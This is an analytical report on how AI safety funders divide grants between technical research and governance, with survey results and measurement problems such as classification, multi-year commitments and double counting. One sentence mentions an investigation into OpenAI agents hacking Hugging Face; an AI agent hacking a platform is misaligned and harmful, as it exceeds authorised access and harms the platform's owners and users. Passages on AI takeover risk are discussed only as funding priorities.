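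Tallinn's public position is now stricter than most items on that list. In December 2026, he called for a moratorium on further training of AI models that would still let people use existing ones, as Daily Baltic's *Jaan Tallinn warns AI could threaten humanity with extinction* (2026) reported. His main fear was that models would begin improving themselves without human involvement.

SFF's grants match these views only loosely. Governance was the largest category in 2025, and an earlier round funded work on hardware-enabled guarantees, which closely matches Tallinn's interest in hardware controls. But three groups that mainly push for limits on AI developers (MIRI, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Secure AI Project) received $2.8 million, or 8% of the 2025 round. Other recipients also push for limits, so the total share is higher, but much of the governance money went to think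 tanks and university centers.

One reason for the loose fit is that Tallinn leaves many decisions to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) evaluators. SFF expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in 2025, including $2 million to $4 million from its three-person panel on freedom. That panel recommended $13.99 million, which was 41% of the final total instead of the expected 20%. The panel on fairness had the same planned budget but recommended only $1.8 million. The evaluators' opinions clearly had a large effect, though all three panels recommended more money for governance than for technical work.

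The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF) plans for 2026 also went beyond restricting AI. About 30% of the money it originally planned to distribute was for separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. The organizers hoped that enhancing human intelligence would help people keep pace with AI, which fits Tallinn's constructive priorities. The animal welfare round was less directly related to AI, partly through the idea that how people treat animals could influence the values of future AI systems.

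Tallinn's investments raise a version of the uncertainty that worried Open Philanthropy, about whether the overall effect is good or bad. He has invested in Anthropic and has described a rough policy of investing in AI companies and spending the proceeds on AI safety. This makes more money available if AI advances quickly, which is when safety work is most needed. Critics reply that the investments may also help the companies speed up AI development. Tallinn accepts that their overall effect is uncertain, and has said that SFF's evaluators often discuss the same problem.

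#### Funders that say less

The other funders have explained less, so their reasons are mostly inferences from what kind of organization they are.

Longview Philanthropy mostly advises other donors, so its split depends partly on what those donors already want to fund. It doesn't seem to have published an argument that governance should receive more than technical research.

The Future of Life Institute describes its aim as "fighting for a human future" and says it wants AI to benefit everyone. It focuses on communications and policy projects, which is consistent with believing that public pressure can change how companies develop AI, but this doesn't explain why it has also given grants to technical researchers.

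Schmidt Sciences mainly funds academic research, so technical AI safety suits it but lobbying doesn't. Most of its wider AI program is about using AI for good or making AI more capable, so its preference for technical safety work probably reflects how it normally gives more than its view of regulation.

The OpenAI Foundation organizes its "AI resilience" program around problems instead of types of work, much as Coefficient Giving does with its three-part scheme. The foundation's stake in OpenAI may also influence what it funds, although it hasn't given this as a reason. AI safety laws would regulate OpenAI, so the foundation seems unlikely to pay for campaigns to impose strict limits on the company.

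These examples suggest that funders with similar worries about AI can fund very different work. They differ in who supplies their money, who evaluates proposals and what they already know how to fund.

### Strategy or staffing?

Coefficient Giving could have chosen its split by judging which work does more good. The split could also be partly an unplanned result of which teams had staff available to make grants. The evidence for the staffing explanation is stronger than one might expect from the public strategy documents.

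Information security is probably the clearest case. Open Philanthropy recognized early that stolen model weights could be a serious problem, but for several years nobody on its staff was clearly responsible for it. Berger later thought Open Philanthropy had been too slow to hire for this work. It already believed in the work, so a lack of interest can't explain the delay.

Open Philanthropy's total for technical research was also low in 2024 partly because of staffing. Ajeya Cotra, who had managed the technical grants, decided to concentrate on tracking AI capabilities and planning for short timelines. Open Philanthropy searched for a senior outsider with technical safety experience but didn't find one, so Peter Favaloro took over late in the year.

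The later growth also tracked staffing closely. The technical team and its giving both roughly tripled, so giving per person barely changed, from about $23 million in 2024 to $26 million in 2025. These figures are rough because the team was still growing during 2025, but they are consistent with a fairly fixed limit on how much money each person can handle.

Coefficient Giving made the same point about new staff in its spring 2026 hiring appeal. It estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. If it hired one fewer person, most of that money would go unspent for another year. Coefficient Giving had an obvious reason to stress the importance of the jobs, but its teams also said that they often hired fewer people than planned, and they extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

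If those estimates are right, one hire could noticeably change the split. The next table adds a single grantmaker's first-year grants to the 2025 totals:

| Extra grants | Governance's share if the hire makes governance grants | Governance's share if the hire makes technical grants |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% |
| $30 million | 52% | 43% |
| $100 million | 60% | 35% |

So a single successful or failed search could determine which side received more money in a given year.

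Staff numbers can't fully explain the split, though. The governance team was nearly twice as large as the technical team but gave out about 47% of the two teams' grant money in 2025. Its share would have been about 65% if the money had been proportional to staff. Each technical staff member could give out more money, perhaps because the team had a detailed open call, a simpler approval process for it, and applicants who needed expensive computing.

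The shortage is also partly a choice. One critic, who sometimes evaluates grants for SFF, named five organizations that could each use another $10 million, including METR and MATS. SFF regularly hires temporary evaluators who decide in a month or two where to give millions of dollars, and the critic couldn't see why Coefficient Giving needed so many more permanent staff to do something similar.

Muehlhauser replied that a group could have room for more money even if its next project wasn't good enough for Coefficient Giving to fund. Other groups wanted more independent donors, or were waiting for staff to review them. Much of the new employees' time would also go to developing strategies and finding founders, which takes longer than assessing applications. This is reasonable, but it means the shortage depends on how selective Coefficient Giving wants to be and which kinds of grants it prefers.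 The same staff could give away more money with a lower bar and more open calls.

There is also evidence of deliberate strategy. Open Philanthropy expanded its technical team because it thought technical research had become more useful. Its earlier disappointment with technical grants had also made that work a lower priority. In 2020, its doubts about regulation affected which governance projects it funded, even when staff were available to consider others.

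But the strategy seems to have been too loose to produce a particular split. In March 2026, Coefficient Giving said that three of its longest-serving people on big-picture AI strategy, Cotra, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith, had left during 2025. It said it increasingly needed researchers who could turn theoretical work into funding plans, and was considering rebuilding that team. It also didn't foresee how quickly its AI giving would grow that year. A funder with a detailed plan for balancing technical and governance work would probably have had a clearer idea of its total.

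A third factor is whether there is anything suitable to fund. In 2020, Open Philanthropy said that its yearly governance spending depended on staff time and especially on which opportunities it found. Its list has two grants for 2019 and 17 for 2020, but 2019 probably had much more money because one of its two grants was the $55 million for CSET. Technical funding in 2026 also depended on what there was to fund, since Coefficient Giving could give Resolution $160 million only after somebody had started it.

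The split most plausibly reflects a combination of funders' strategy, their staffing and the supply of good organizations. Strategy determines which teams exist and rules out some projects, while the other two largely determine how much each side receives in a given year. Strategy probably has more influence over several years, because a funder can hire people and help start organizations in the areas it cares about.

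Hiring on Watney's team could help show whether staffing is the main constraint on US policy grants. If it is, grants should rise in 2027 as the team fills up, even if Congress is no more interested in AI safety than it was in 2024. If Congress does become more interested, a rise would be harder to interpret. If the team is fully staffed and grants still don't rise, the more likely cause would be a shortage of good organizations or a high bar for funding them.

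## How would people in the field divide resources?

In a February 2026 survey, leaders of work on AI and other catastrophic risks mostly wanted extra resources to go to advocacy and policy. Technical safety research came tenth out of 14 options. But the respondents were a small, selected group, and they were choosing where to add resources, not how to divide the whole budget. None of the surveys discussed here asked what share of the total should go to technical or governance work.

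### What summit attendees wanted more of

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for people who lead work on existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. The organizers surveyed attendees before the 2026 summit, and 59 agreed to make their answers public.

One question asked respondents to pick up to three sub-fields to which it was most important to "direct significantly more resources". The top four were advocacy; policy and governance; corporate advocacy (trying to change how companies behave); and relations between China and the US. Only 15% of the 58 respondents, or about nine, picked technical AI safety research.

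If everyone had spread all three picks evenly over the 14 options, about 12 people would have picked each one. Only about three fewer picked technical research, so its exact rank doesn't mean much. The top four options all involve working with institutions, which is more informative.

The format also gave institutional work an advantage in the total number of picks, because respondents could use all three picks on different forms of it but only one on technical safety research. The picks are therefore a poor guide to how much money respondents wanted each side to have.

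Some of the enthusiasm for governance may come from worry about people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state, rather than from disappointment with technical research. Making AI do what its operators want doesn't solve that problem, since the operators may be the ones seizing power. When respondents rated whether several risks should get more or less attention, from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), this risk scored +0.78 on average, and 43 of the 59 wanted more work on it. AI systems taking over for their own ends scored −0.14.

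The average was −0.14, but answers varied with how soon respondents expected AI to be able to do over 90% of jobs. Those who expected it by 2032 leaned toward more work on AI takeover, while those who expected it later leaned clearly toward less.

### The next dollar and the whole budget

The summit survey asked where to add resources, given what the field already does. A respondent could therefore want most of the new money to go to governance and still think technical research should remain the largest part of total spending.

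For example, suppose a field spends $100 million a year, with $60 million for technical work and $40 million for governance. Someone who thinks the right split is 55% to 45% gets another $20 million to hand out:

| | Now | Preferred split of $120 million | Share of the new money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | $60 million | $66 million | $6 million (30%) |
| Governance | $40 million | $54 million | $14 million (70%) |

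This person gives governance 70% of the new money but only 45% of the whole budget. They would appear to favor governance in a survey about additional resources, but technical work in a survey about the total.

How people would divide resources also depends on what they think the current split is. Coefficient Giving's technical and governance spending was nearly even in 2025, but someone who mostly meets fellows from technical programs might think the field is overwhelmingly technical. The summit survey had no question about what respondents thought the current split was.

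Some surveys specify whether a question is about where the next dollar should go or which area matters more overall. *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II* (Brazilek, Woodward and Tidmarsh, 2026) included a footnote saying that a question comparing two kinds of AI risk was about the next dollar. None of the footnoted questions compared technical work with governance.

Even when the question is clear, people can confuse how the whole budget should be divided with where the next dollar should go. In a 2023 survey, organizers of a meeting on effective altruism asked what share of that community's people and money should go to AI safety, and told respondents to assume it was currently 30%. Some gave figures of up to about 100%. One respondent wasn't excited about the community's "current marginal use of resources" and suggested that this might mean 25%, which bases an answer about the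 whole budget on a judgment about the next dollar.

A similar survey in 2024 also covered the whole budget. Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 25 attendees of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who run effective altruism organizations. On average, they thought 26.8% of the community's money should go to AI over the next five years, though answers ranged from about 5% to 45%. The survey didn't divide the AI money between technical and governance work.

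### Objections to the summit survey

The strongest criticism in the comments on the results was that the summit invited people who already shared certain views. One commenter guessed that the circle the attendees came from represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another named five groups as outside that circle, including MIRI, PauseAI, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee replied that two or three of the five were decently represented.

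Selection could have biased the result in either direction. More people from MIRI and PauseAI would probably have meant more votes for advocacy, and more academics would probably have meant more for technical research. The results are fairly good evidence of this circle's views but poor evidence of views across AI safety.

The first commenter also objected that the organizers' reading list included memos by prominent people, several of which recommended more work on the risk of people using AI to seize power. If attendees read the memos before answering, the survey partly measured how persuasive they were.

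The organizer agreed that the event selected for certain views and that some people had read the memos first, but thought the effect was smaller than the commenter implied. Soon after the memo site opened, attendees' votes determined which memos were most prominent, and some memos the organizers had highlighted got fewer votes than others. The organizer also thought many attendees had probably answered before reading much, but didn't have full data on this. The organizer had run the survey partly because people already disagreed about how the field was dividing its resources.

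A third objection was that the rating question was ambiguous. Some people might have wanted everything to grow and given every risk a high score, while others might have assumed a fixed total and marked some risks down. The −0.14 average could therefore reflect a wish to move resources elsewhere rather than a belief that the field does too much work on AI takeover. The ambiguity matters less for the sub-fields, because everyone could pick only three.

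### What kinds of people does the field need?

Talent surveys don't show a simple preference for governance. Justen, Base and Li sent their 2023 survey to 54 AI safety experts and got 19 replies. Eight respondents worked only on technical safety, eight only on governance, and three on both.

The experts were asked which groups they would like to see more outreach to, taking into account how hard each group is to reach. Information security experts came first, followed by academics in machine learning or computer science and promising machine learning PhD students. The two sides mostly agreed:

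| Respondents | First choice | Next choices |
|---|---|---|
| Governance-focused | Information security experts | Current policymakers, then machine learning PhD students and graduate policy students (tied) |
| Technical-focused | Information security experts and machine learning PhD students (tied) | Current policymakers and academics in machine learning or computer science (tied) |

Governance people wanted more machine learning students, and technical people wanted more policymakers. The exact order isn't reliable with so few respondents, but neither group appears to have simply asked for more people like itself. Two respondents also wanted interventions that would give technical alignment research more time, which would often mean using policy.

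The 2024 attendees rated government and policy expertise among the most valuable skills to recruit for over the next five years, along with leadership, management and media experience. They rated many technical skills lower. But the question covered the whole effective altruism movement, including its work on global health and animal welfare, where machine learning skills are less useful. In addition, some attendees were there because they worked in communications or fundraising.

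More recent evidence on governance hiring is scarce. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review from spring 2026, found enough material to describe a shortage of senior technical researchers who could supervise junior ones, but the most complete public account of what governance employers wanted was from 2023. Newer unpublished data suggested a need for experienced political operators and for people with both technical and policy skills. Demand for information security experts was still high.

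Employers could want more governance staff without wanting governance to get a larger share of the budget, since a shortage also depends on how many suitable people are looking for jobs. The review estimates that policy fellowships produce a few hundred graduates a year, far fewer than research fellowships do. At least a few policy programs left places unfilled despite having plenty of applicants. More money wouldn't have helped those programs much unless it attracted better candidates.

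### Putting a price on policy

In *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to compare the two kinds of work more directly by asking blog readers with experience in AI alignment, especially in grantmaking, to value various outcomes. He excluded 11 of the 61 respondents, mostly for failing a comprehension check. The post probably dates from around summer 2024, because someone at MATS commented that that summer's cohort was its largest so far.

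The unit of value was one extra technical alignment researcher graduating from a program like MATS. The median respondent valued $1 million in the hands of a good grantmaker at eight of these researchers, or $125,000 each. The table gives other median values, worked out from the exchange rates that commenters quoted:

| Outcome | Value in technical researchers |
|---|---|
| One typical policy person | 0.7 |
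| One AI journalist | 1.2 |
| One technical academic | 5 |
| One extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| A five-point improvement at one big AI company | 20 |
| A five-point improvement in US AI policy | 65 |

The five points are percentiles. Respondents had to imagine all the AI policies that the US might plausibly end up with, ranked from worst to best, and then move the expected result from the middle of that ranking to the 55th percentile. They valued this at about $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or 13 technical academics. (The company figure is less reliable, because Alexander added that question after some people had already replied.)

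One commenter, who admitted bias, thought the value for US policy was far too low because the US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies and has a $6 trillion budget and the world's most powerful military. The commenter thought respondents were "massively overrating the importance of the alignment community relative to the US government".

Extending the numbers supports this objection. If every five points were worth $8.1 million, moving US policy from the middle of the ranking to the best result would be worth about $81 million, less than Coefficient Giving's governance team gave in 2025. That seems much too low for the best AI policy the US could plausibly adopt, even to someone who doubts that regulation usually works. However, Alexander asked only about a small improvement, and respondents might not have valued a large one at the same rate.

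Another commenter mostly agreed with the objection but suggested a possible defense. The best AI think tanks were asking for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seemed fairly influential, so perhaps $8 million could buy a five-point improvement. In that case the two would be worth the same to a funder, however important US policy is. This argument is about what additional money would achieve, and it depends on a figure nobody has measured.

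The comparison between individuals is also doubtful. A third commenter pointed out that most technical researchers have around five years of research and work experience, while the survey's typical policy person was much less qualified than that and its extraordinary policy person was much more qualified. The commenter would have valued someone who really knew how government works at more than ten times the typical policy person. The 0.7 in the table may therefore reflect differences in experience more than the value of policy work.

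Alexander found that separating people with policy experience from those with technical experience hardly changed the results. So the low value for US policy probably wasn't due to technical people outvoting policy people, although both groups read the same blog.

Even with accurate values, a funder would need to know what each outcome costs. According to the commenter from MATS, adding one person to a cohort cost about a fifth to a quarter of Alexander's rounded figure of $100,000 per researcher, or $20,000 to $25,000. At that rate, 65 extra places would cost $1.3 million to $1.6 million. By the respondents' own values, a five-point policy improvement would have to cost less than that to be the better purchase. But another commenter noted that the last person admitted is likely to be weaker than the typical graduate, and that other groups have often paid for some of that person's earlier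 training. Both would make extra researchers more expensive than this estimate.

### Surveys that don't compare the two sides

Other surveys cover priorities within technical or governance work. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate the importance and tractability of research areas in AI reliability and security, and multiplied the two ratings to get a score out of 25. Forecasting AI capabilities scored highest, and six of the top ten areas were about improving tests for dangerous capabilities. Some scores are averages of only four people's ratings.

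These favorites are among the hardest areas to classify as technical or governance work. The scores also don't account for how much money each area already receives, so an area could score highly and still not need more. Tests of AI systems, for example, received at least half of Coefficient Giving's technical money in 2024.

On the governance side, Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked people in late 2022 how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals. It got 107 replies from the 229 people it contacted, a much larger group than any of the others here. But it compared governance goals only with one another.

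In 2026, the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, almost held a debate that would have compared the two more directly. Users voted on the subject of a debate week, and one option was the statement that working through policy and institutions now does more for AI safety than technical alignment research does (Tremlett, 2026, *Vote on our next debate week (CLOSED)*). It came second. The organizers vetoed the top two topics without giving detailed reasons and held the March debate on the third (Tremlett, 2026, *Help me refine the Forum's-choice debate topic*). The vote shows only that people wanted to discuss the statement, since someone who disagreed with it could also have voted for it.

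### Do the large technical grants conflict with these preferences?

A few months after the summit survey, Coefficient Giving announced $160 million for Resolution and more than $70 million for Redwood Research, both technical groups. These grants probably conflict less with what the attendees wanted than they appear to.

One reason is that the options had changed, since Resolution didn't exist in February. It argues that alignment theory deserves much more money now because the best AI systems have become good enough to make real progress on it. It also thinks theory offers more ways to check whether an answer is right than experiments do. If Resolution is right, the next dollar for technical research could do more good in July than attendees had assumed in February.

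Some attendees would probably still disagree. One of the main debates in the summit's memos was whether using AI to automate alignment research is a real strategy. Some writers thought it was, while others questioned how it differed from building superintelligence and hoping for the best. Resolution's grant is partly a bet that the strategy is real, so people who doubt that could reasonably think the money should have gone elsewhere.

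The grants also didn't necessarily take money from governance. Coefficient Giving says it is limited mainly by staff time, and Resolution's grant took only six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. Attendees' memos broadly agreed that the field was shorter of talent than of money. When people are the main constraint, a funder can make a very large technical grant and still fund every governance project it has the staff to assess and thinks is good enough.

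Dollar amounts can also be a misleading measure of priorities. Someone who picked advocacy in February might have wanted a few more good organizations, each costing several million dollars a year, while a technical group may need that much for computing alone. Advocacy has also received new money from other sources, including Anthropic's July gift to Public First Action.

Coefficient Giving expected its governance giving to grow in 2026, but it hasn't published a total for the year. The conflict between technical and governance funding would be clearer if it had held back governance funding to pay for technical research.

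If the field has become more technical since February, the same attendees would have more reason to pick policy in the next survey, even if their views on the best overall split hadn't changed. The organizers could check for this by also asking what percentage of the whole budget each side should get.

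## Why is the split hard to measure?

The split is hard to measure mainly because much of the money pays for work that could count as either technical or governance. Reclassifying evaluations alone can change governance's share by 30 percentage points or more. Multi-year grants, double counting and missing records usually matter less, except when a single commitment is very large. The errors bias estimates in different directions, so no simple correction would fix every estimate.

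### Four large grants

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving named four of its recent AI safety grants: $160 million for Resolution, more than $70 million for Redwood Research, $68 million for Epoch AI and an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute. They total $308 million if Redwood's grant is exactly $70 million. Three of the recipients mainly do technical research, so the split depends on how one counts Epoch AI:

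| Treatment of Epoch AI | Technical | Governance | Governance's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | $240 million | $68 million | 22% |
| Half and half | $274 million | $34 million | 11% |
| Technical | $308 million | $0 | 0% |
| Left out | $240 million | $0 | 0% |

Each row is defensible. Berger described Epoch AI's work in 2025 as one of the governance team's successes, which supports the first row. But Coefficient Giving also used Epoch AI as an example in a post about its technical safety, security and field-building portfolio.

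The other three grants are easier to classify, but they aren't purely technical. Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such investigations can help outsiders hold a company to account. Tsimerman's Mathematical AI Safety Institute will develop methods for quantifying AI risks (Hemmadi, 2026), and regulators could use the resulting numbers too. Counting both the institute and Epoch AI as governance would raise governance's share to 25%.

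Spreading each grant over its term also changes the split. Epoch AI accounts for 49% of the money committed in the Redwood and Epoch AI grants, but 39% of the money per year ($23 million, against $35 million for Redwood).

There is no public term for the other two. The next table tries three possible terms for Resolution, includes the conditional part of its grant, and assumes that the institute's $10 million covers one year:

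| Resolution's term | Technical, per year | Epoch AI, per year | Epoch AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $125 million | $23 million | 15% |
| Three years | $98 million | $23 million | 19% |
| Five years | $77 million | $23 million | 23% |

So the choice of term changes the result by about 8 points, while the classification of Epoch AI changes it by up to 22.

Coefficient Giving picked these four grants to show that it was making larger grants more quickly, so they are not a representative sample. None of them went to a think tank or a campaign group, but even if none counts as governance work, that is not evidence that Coefficient Giving had stopped funding governance.

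### Work that serves both sides

How evaluations are classified has a larger effect on the split because they received so much of the money. They received 68% of the $28 million in Open Philanthropy's technical grants for 2024, according to an outside count that is the lowest of several totals for that year. If all evaluations were counted as governance work, $19 million would move from technical to governance, leaving about $9 million for technical work.

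The effect on the split depends on how much governance received, and there is no public total for 2024. Suppose it also received $28 million:

| Treatment of evaluations | Technical | Governance | Governance's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | $28 million | $28 million | 50% |
| Left out | $9 million | $28 million | 76% |
| Half and half | $18.5 million | $37.5 million | 67% |
| Governance | $9 million | $47 million | 84% |

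Moving money from one category to the other changes the split more than leaving it out, because it adds to one side as well as subtracting from the other. Dividing the money evenly is probably more accurate than assigning it all to one side, since governments and AI companies were both using some of these tests.

Coefficient Giving hasn't published how much of its 2025 funding went to evaluations. Reclassifying a fifth of that year's $157 million in technical grants as governance would raise governance's share from 47% to 58%. That share would fall if the governance team's own evaluation and security grants were counted as technical.

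The funder's public categories don't settle these cases. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, a list of its grants, puts all of these under the same focus area:

- $2,995,207 in general support for GovAI
- $2,320,000 for Global Shield's advocacy on global catastrophic risks
- $615,000 for the University of Illinois to study zero-knowledge proofs for AI audits

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for showing that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. An AI company might use one to prove something about a model to an auditor while keeping the model secret. Research on these proofs is technical but serves governance, and the focus area doesn't show either fact.

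### Labeling whole organizations

Classifying general support grants by each recipient's main work hides any smaller lines of work. For example, Open Philanthropy made a two-year, $23.6 million grant to MATS in 2025. According to Open Philanthropy's description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Research*, MATS covers alignment, interpretability and governance, and the grant is part of the funder's capacity building program.

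Governance made up 16% to 29% of MATS's summer 2026 offers. If the MATS grant were divided the same way, about $4 million to $7 million of it would go to governance. Labeling the whole grant as technical would miscount that money, while labeling it as field-building would leave $17 million to $20 million of support for technical training out of the comparison. These figures are rough, since computing may make technical fellows more expensive.

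Putting a whole organization in one category can undercount either kind of work. Counting all of FAR.AI as technical leaves out its new governance division, while counting all of Epoch AI as governance leaves out its technical work building benchmarks.

An organization's label can also go out of date. MIRI changed its mission in 2024, so applying its current label to earlier grants would count years of technical funding as governance funding and make governance's recent growth look smaller than it was.

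Organizations' names are also a poor guide to the work they do. The Future of Life Institute listed eight grants for 2025, worth $7.08 million, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. The largest was $2.3 million for the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment. "Alignment" suggests technical research, but McAleese's staff count lists the center as a non-technical think tank. Whether 32% of the institute's listed grant money for the year counts as technical therefore depends on how the center is classified. Another $1 million went to HITRECORD, a media company that fits neither category.

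### Promises, approvals and payments

Counting a multi-year commitment in a single year inflates the share of whichever side received the longest and largest grants. In October 2026, the chipmaker NVIDIA committed computing "valued at $250 million" over five years to UK research on the safety and security of AI agents, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. Adding the full amount to the 2025 grants from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) would cut governance's share from 49% to 27%, while adding one year's worth, $50 million, would cut it to 42%.

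The NVIDIA figure is also for donated computing rather than cash, valued at NVIDIA's own price. The researchers might not have bought that much computing at that price. Governance work rarely receives such donations, so counting them as money probably overstates technical funding.

Funders also report grants at different stages. In September 2026, Inside Philanthropy reported that the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in grant commitments across all its programs, approved agreements for over $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million. A comparison of one funder's announcements with another's payments could therefore be off by a factor of about four.

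For smaller funders the difference is usually minor. A report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues on the Long-Term Future Fund's grants up to April 2023 lists $13.0 million recommended and $12.16 million paid, which is 6% less. SFF lowered the total for its 2026 round by about $1.4 million within weeks of announcing it.

Reported funding for a past year can change. Coefficient Giving's public list for its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund showed $97 million for 2025 in mid-September 2026, but $85 million two weeks later. The bulletin's compiler concluded that Coefficient Giving changes the dates or categories of existing grants as well as adding new ones. Two people who download the list a month apart may therefore get different splits for the same year.

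### Money that appears twice

When money passes through two funders, counting it at both inflates the total for the side that receives it. The Alignment Project, for example, funds only technical research, so counting its money twice would inflate the technical side. UK AISI, the government institute that runs the project, says its total is now £27 million (about $34 million at $1.25 to the pound).

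Adding that amount once to the 2025 grants lowers governance's share from 49% to 44%. Double counting the entire project, by adding the amount again as gifts from its backers, would lower the share by about 4 more points, to 40%.

BlueDot Impact is a harder case because it both trains people and makes grants. In 2025, Coefficient Giving gave it $25.6 million to cover three years, according to the *ai safety funder bulletin*. By November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million, almost all of them that year. Coefficient Giving's money would usually count as field-building, while BlueDot's grants go to individual projects that may be technical, governance or biosecurity. Some dollars could therefore be counted twice, and the overlap is hard to notice because they appear in different categories. One can't correct for this by subtracting BlueDot's grants from Coefficient Giving's,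 because some may have been funded from the rest of the $71 million BlueDot has raised.

In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its career transition grants over to BlueDot, along with money to support them. Grants that used to appear individually on Coefficient Giving's list may now appear there as a single field-building grant. That could change the measured split even if the same people get funded.

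Resolution's grant will create another overlap because it includes a small budget for funding alignment research elsewhere and supporting shared infrastructure. The size of that budget isn't public, so nobody can subtract it yet.

Grant records sometimes overlap. Open Philanthropy's list has $2,995,207 in general support for GovAI and a $441,613 field-building grant from February 2025. But Longterm Wiki describes the $2,995,207 as the total of two grants. If the field-building grant is one of those two, GovAI received $3.0 million. Otherwise it received $3.4 million.

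### Money that doesn't appear

Missing grants limit how precisely the split can be measured, even if all the visible ones are classified correctly. If a fraction *p* of the money is missing from the data and governance has a share *g* of the rest, governance's true share lies between (1 − *p*)*g* and (1 − *p*)*g* + *p*, a range as wide as the missing fraction.

Bergal and colleagues reported that 52 Long-Term Future Fund grantees had asked the fund not to publish reports on their grants. These grantees received $1.41 million, or 12% of the money the fund paid out. If the public grants had been split evenly between technical and governance work, governance's share of the total could have been anything from 44% to 56%.

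The problem is probably bigger at Coefficient Giving, whose database generally leaves out the 15% to 20% of its funds that come from donors other than Good Ventures. If a similar share of its AI funding is missing, governance could actually receive anywhere from 40% to 60% when the database shows an even split. Coefficient Giving hasn't made clear whether its team totals include this money.

Berger explained the omission by saying that Open Philanthropy didn't want to take undue credit for other donors' work or cause confusion with Good Ventures' grants. Berger also warned that other donors have their own preferences and restrictions, so the overall distribution no longer simply reflects what the funder's leaders would choose. Even a complete list would therefore be weaker evidence of the leaders' priorities than a list from when nearly all the money came from one source.

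The most visible gap in 2026 is in technical grants. According to the *ai safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving's database on November 1 was missing the grants to Resolution, Redwood Research and Tsimerman's institute. These total at least $240 million, about as much as the 75 grants listed for the funder's main AI program that year. If the listed grants were split evenly between technical and governance work, adding the missing three would cut governance's share from 50% to about 25%. The grants may be missing only because Coefficient Giving had not entered them yet.

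Some technical money could be counted as global health spending. Coefficient Giving invests in for-profit AI and biosecurity companies, and it expects these investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. In October 2026 it announced that it would donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation by default, so that its AI policy funding would be independent of any financial interest in the companies that policy would affect. A list sorted by recipient might record this money only under the malaria charity.

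### Four ways of counting money

The 2026 dataset of AI safety grants and events deals with some of these problems by keeping four kinds of figures apart:

| Kind of figure | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Itemized grants | $763.6 million | 79 entries with a specific amount and year, including some government budgets |
| Donors' annual totals | $304.5 million for Open Philanthropy and $3.6 million for the Long-Term Future Fund | Each funder's giving for a whole year |
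| Investment | $268.5 million | Money that investors put into five startups |
| Pledges, budgets and estimates | Not added up | Promises, organizations' yearly budgets and guesses about the whole field |

The fourth kind has no total because its figures count some of the same money. For instance, an estimate that the field spent $40 million in 2019 already includes the budgets of organizations like MIRI. Pledges can also differ greatly from what a funder eventually pays. The FTX Future Fund promised about $160 million when it launched, but the dataset includes only $18.7 million in AI safety grants from before the fund collapsed.

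The dataset gives two totals for Open Philanthropy's funding. The first, $176.8 million, is the sum of the individual grants that the compiler found. The second, $304.5 million, is the sum of yearly totals through 2024, which include many grants that aren't on the list. Most of the listed grants are also part of the yearly totals, so adding the two figures to get $481 million would count a lot of money twice.

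The larger figure is better for measuring Open Philanthropy's size, but it is still too low because it uses an outside count of $28 million for 2024. Coefficient Giving later gave a figure of $46 million, which would bring the total to about $323 million. The smaller figure is more useful for sorting grants by type, since a yearly total often combines several kinds of work.

The dataset counts its $144 million for SFF as itemized grants, but that figure is the sum of six yearly totals. SFF made 88 grants in 2025, more than the 79 entries in the dataset. A year's grants go to think tanks, researchers and journalists, so one label can't describe them all.

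The Long-Term Future Fund's figures look wrong too. Its itemized grants add up to $6.4 million, but its annual totals add up to only $3.6 million. Both are far below the roughly $35 million the fund gave away over its lifetime.

Keeping the four kinds apart prevents double counting, but it can also mislead. The dataset has only $1.04 million in itemized grants for interpretability, and its compiler concluded that the number of papers on the subject was about 37 times what that funding would predict. But the dataset counts Goodfire's $50 million separately, as investment. Adding it would multiply interpretability's money by almost 50 and eliminate the gap.

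### A better way to report the split

Funders could avoid many of these problems by publishing a little more about each grant:

- **Type of work:** technical, governance, field-building or mixed. For mixed grants, the funder would name the work, such as evaluations or information security.
- **Amount per year:** the start date, the term and any conditional money.
- **Governance's share:** a low and a high estimate.
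- **Regranting:** whether any of the money came from another funder or will go to further recipients.

A funder could include its private grants in the yearly totals without naming the recipients. Adding up the low estimates, weighted by each grant's yearly amount, would give the bottom of a range for governance's share, and adding up the high estimates the same way would give the top.

Here is how the four grants from September 2026 might look. The shares are made up for illustration, as are the terms for Resolution (three years) and the institute (one year):

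| Recipient | Type | Amount per year | Governance's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Technical | $53 million | 0% |
| Redwood Research | Technical | $35 million | 0–10% |
| Epoch AI | Mixed: forecasting and benchmarks | $23 million | 30–70% |
| Mathematical AI Safety Institute | Technical | $10 million | 0–20% |
| All four | | $121 million | 6–18% |

A range of 6% to 18% is less tidy than "78% technical, 22% governance", but it shows how much the result depends on judgment. Readers who disagree with an estimate could change it and recalculate the total.

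The extra work seems manageable. Coefficient Giving's two main lists for this area had 232 grants for 2025, and the person who investigated a grant should be able to estimate its split in a few minutes. Funders could also start with grants above $1 million. The estimates would still be subjective. Recipients of general support might also change their plans later, so funders would need to update the estimates for the largest grants.

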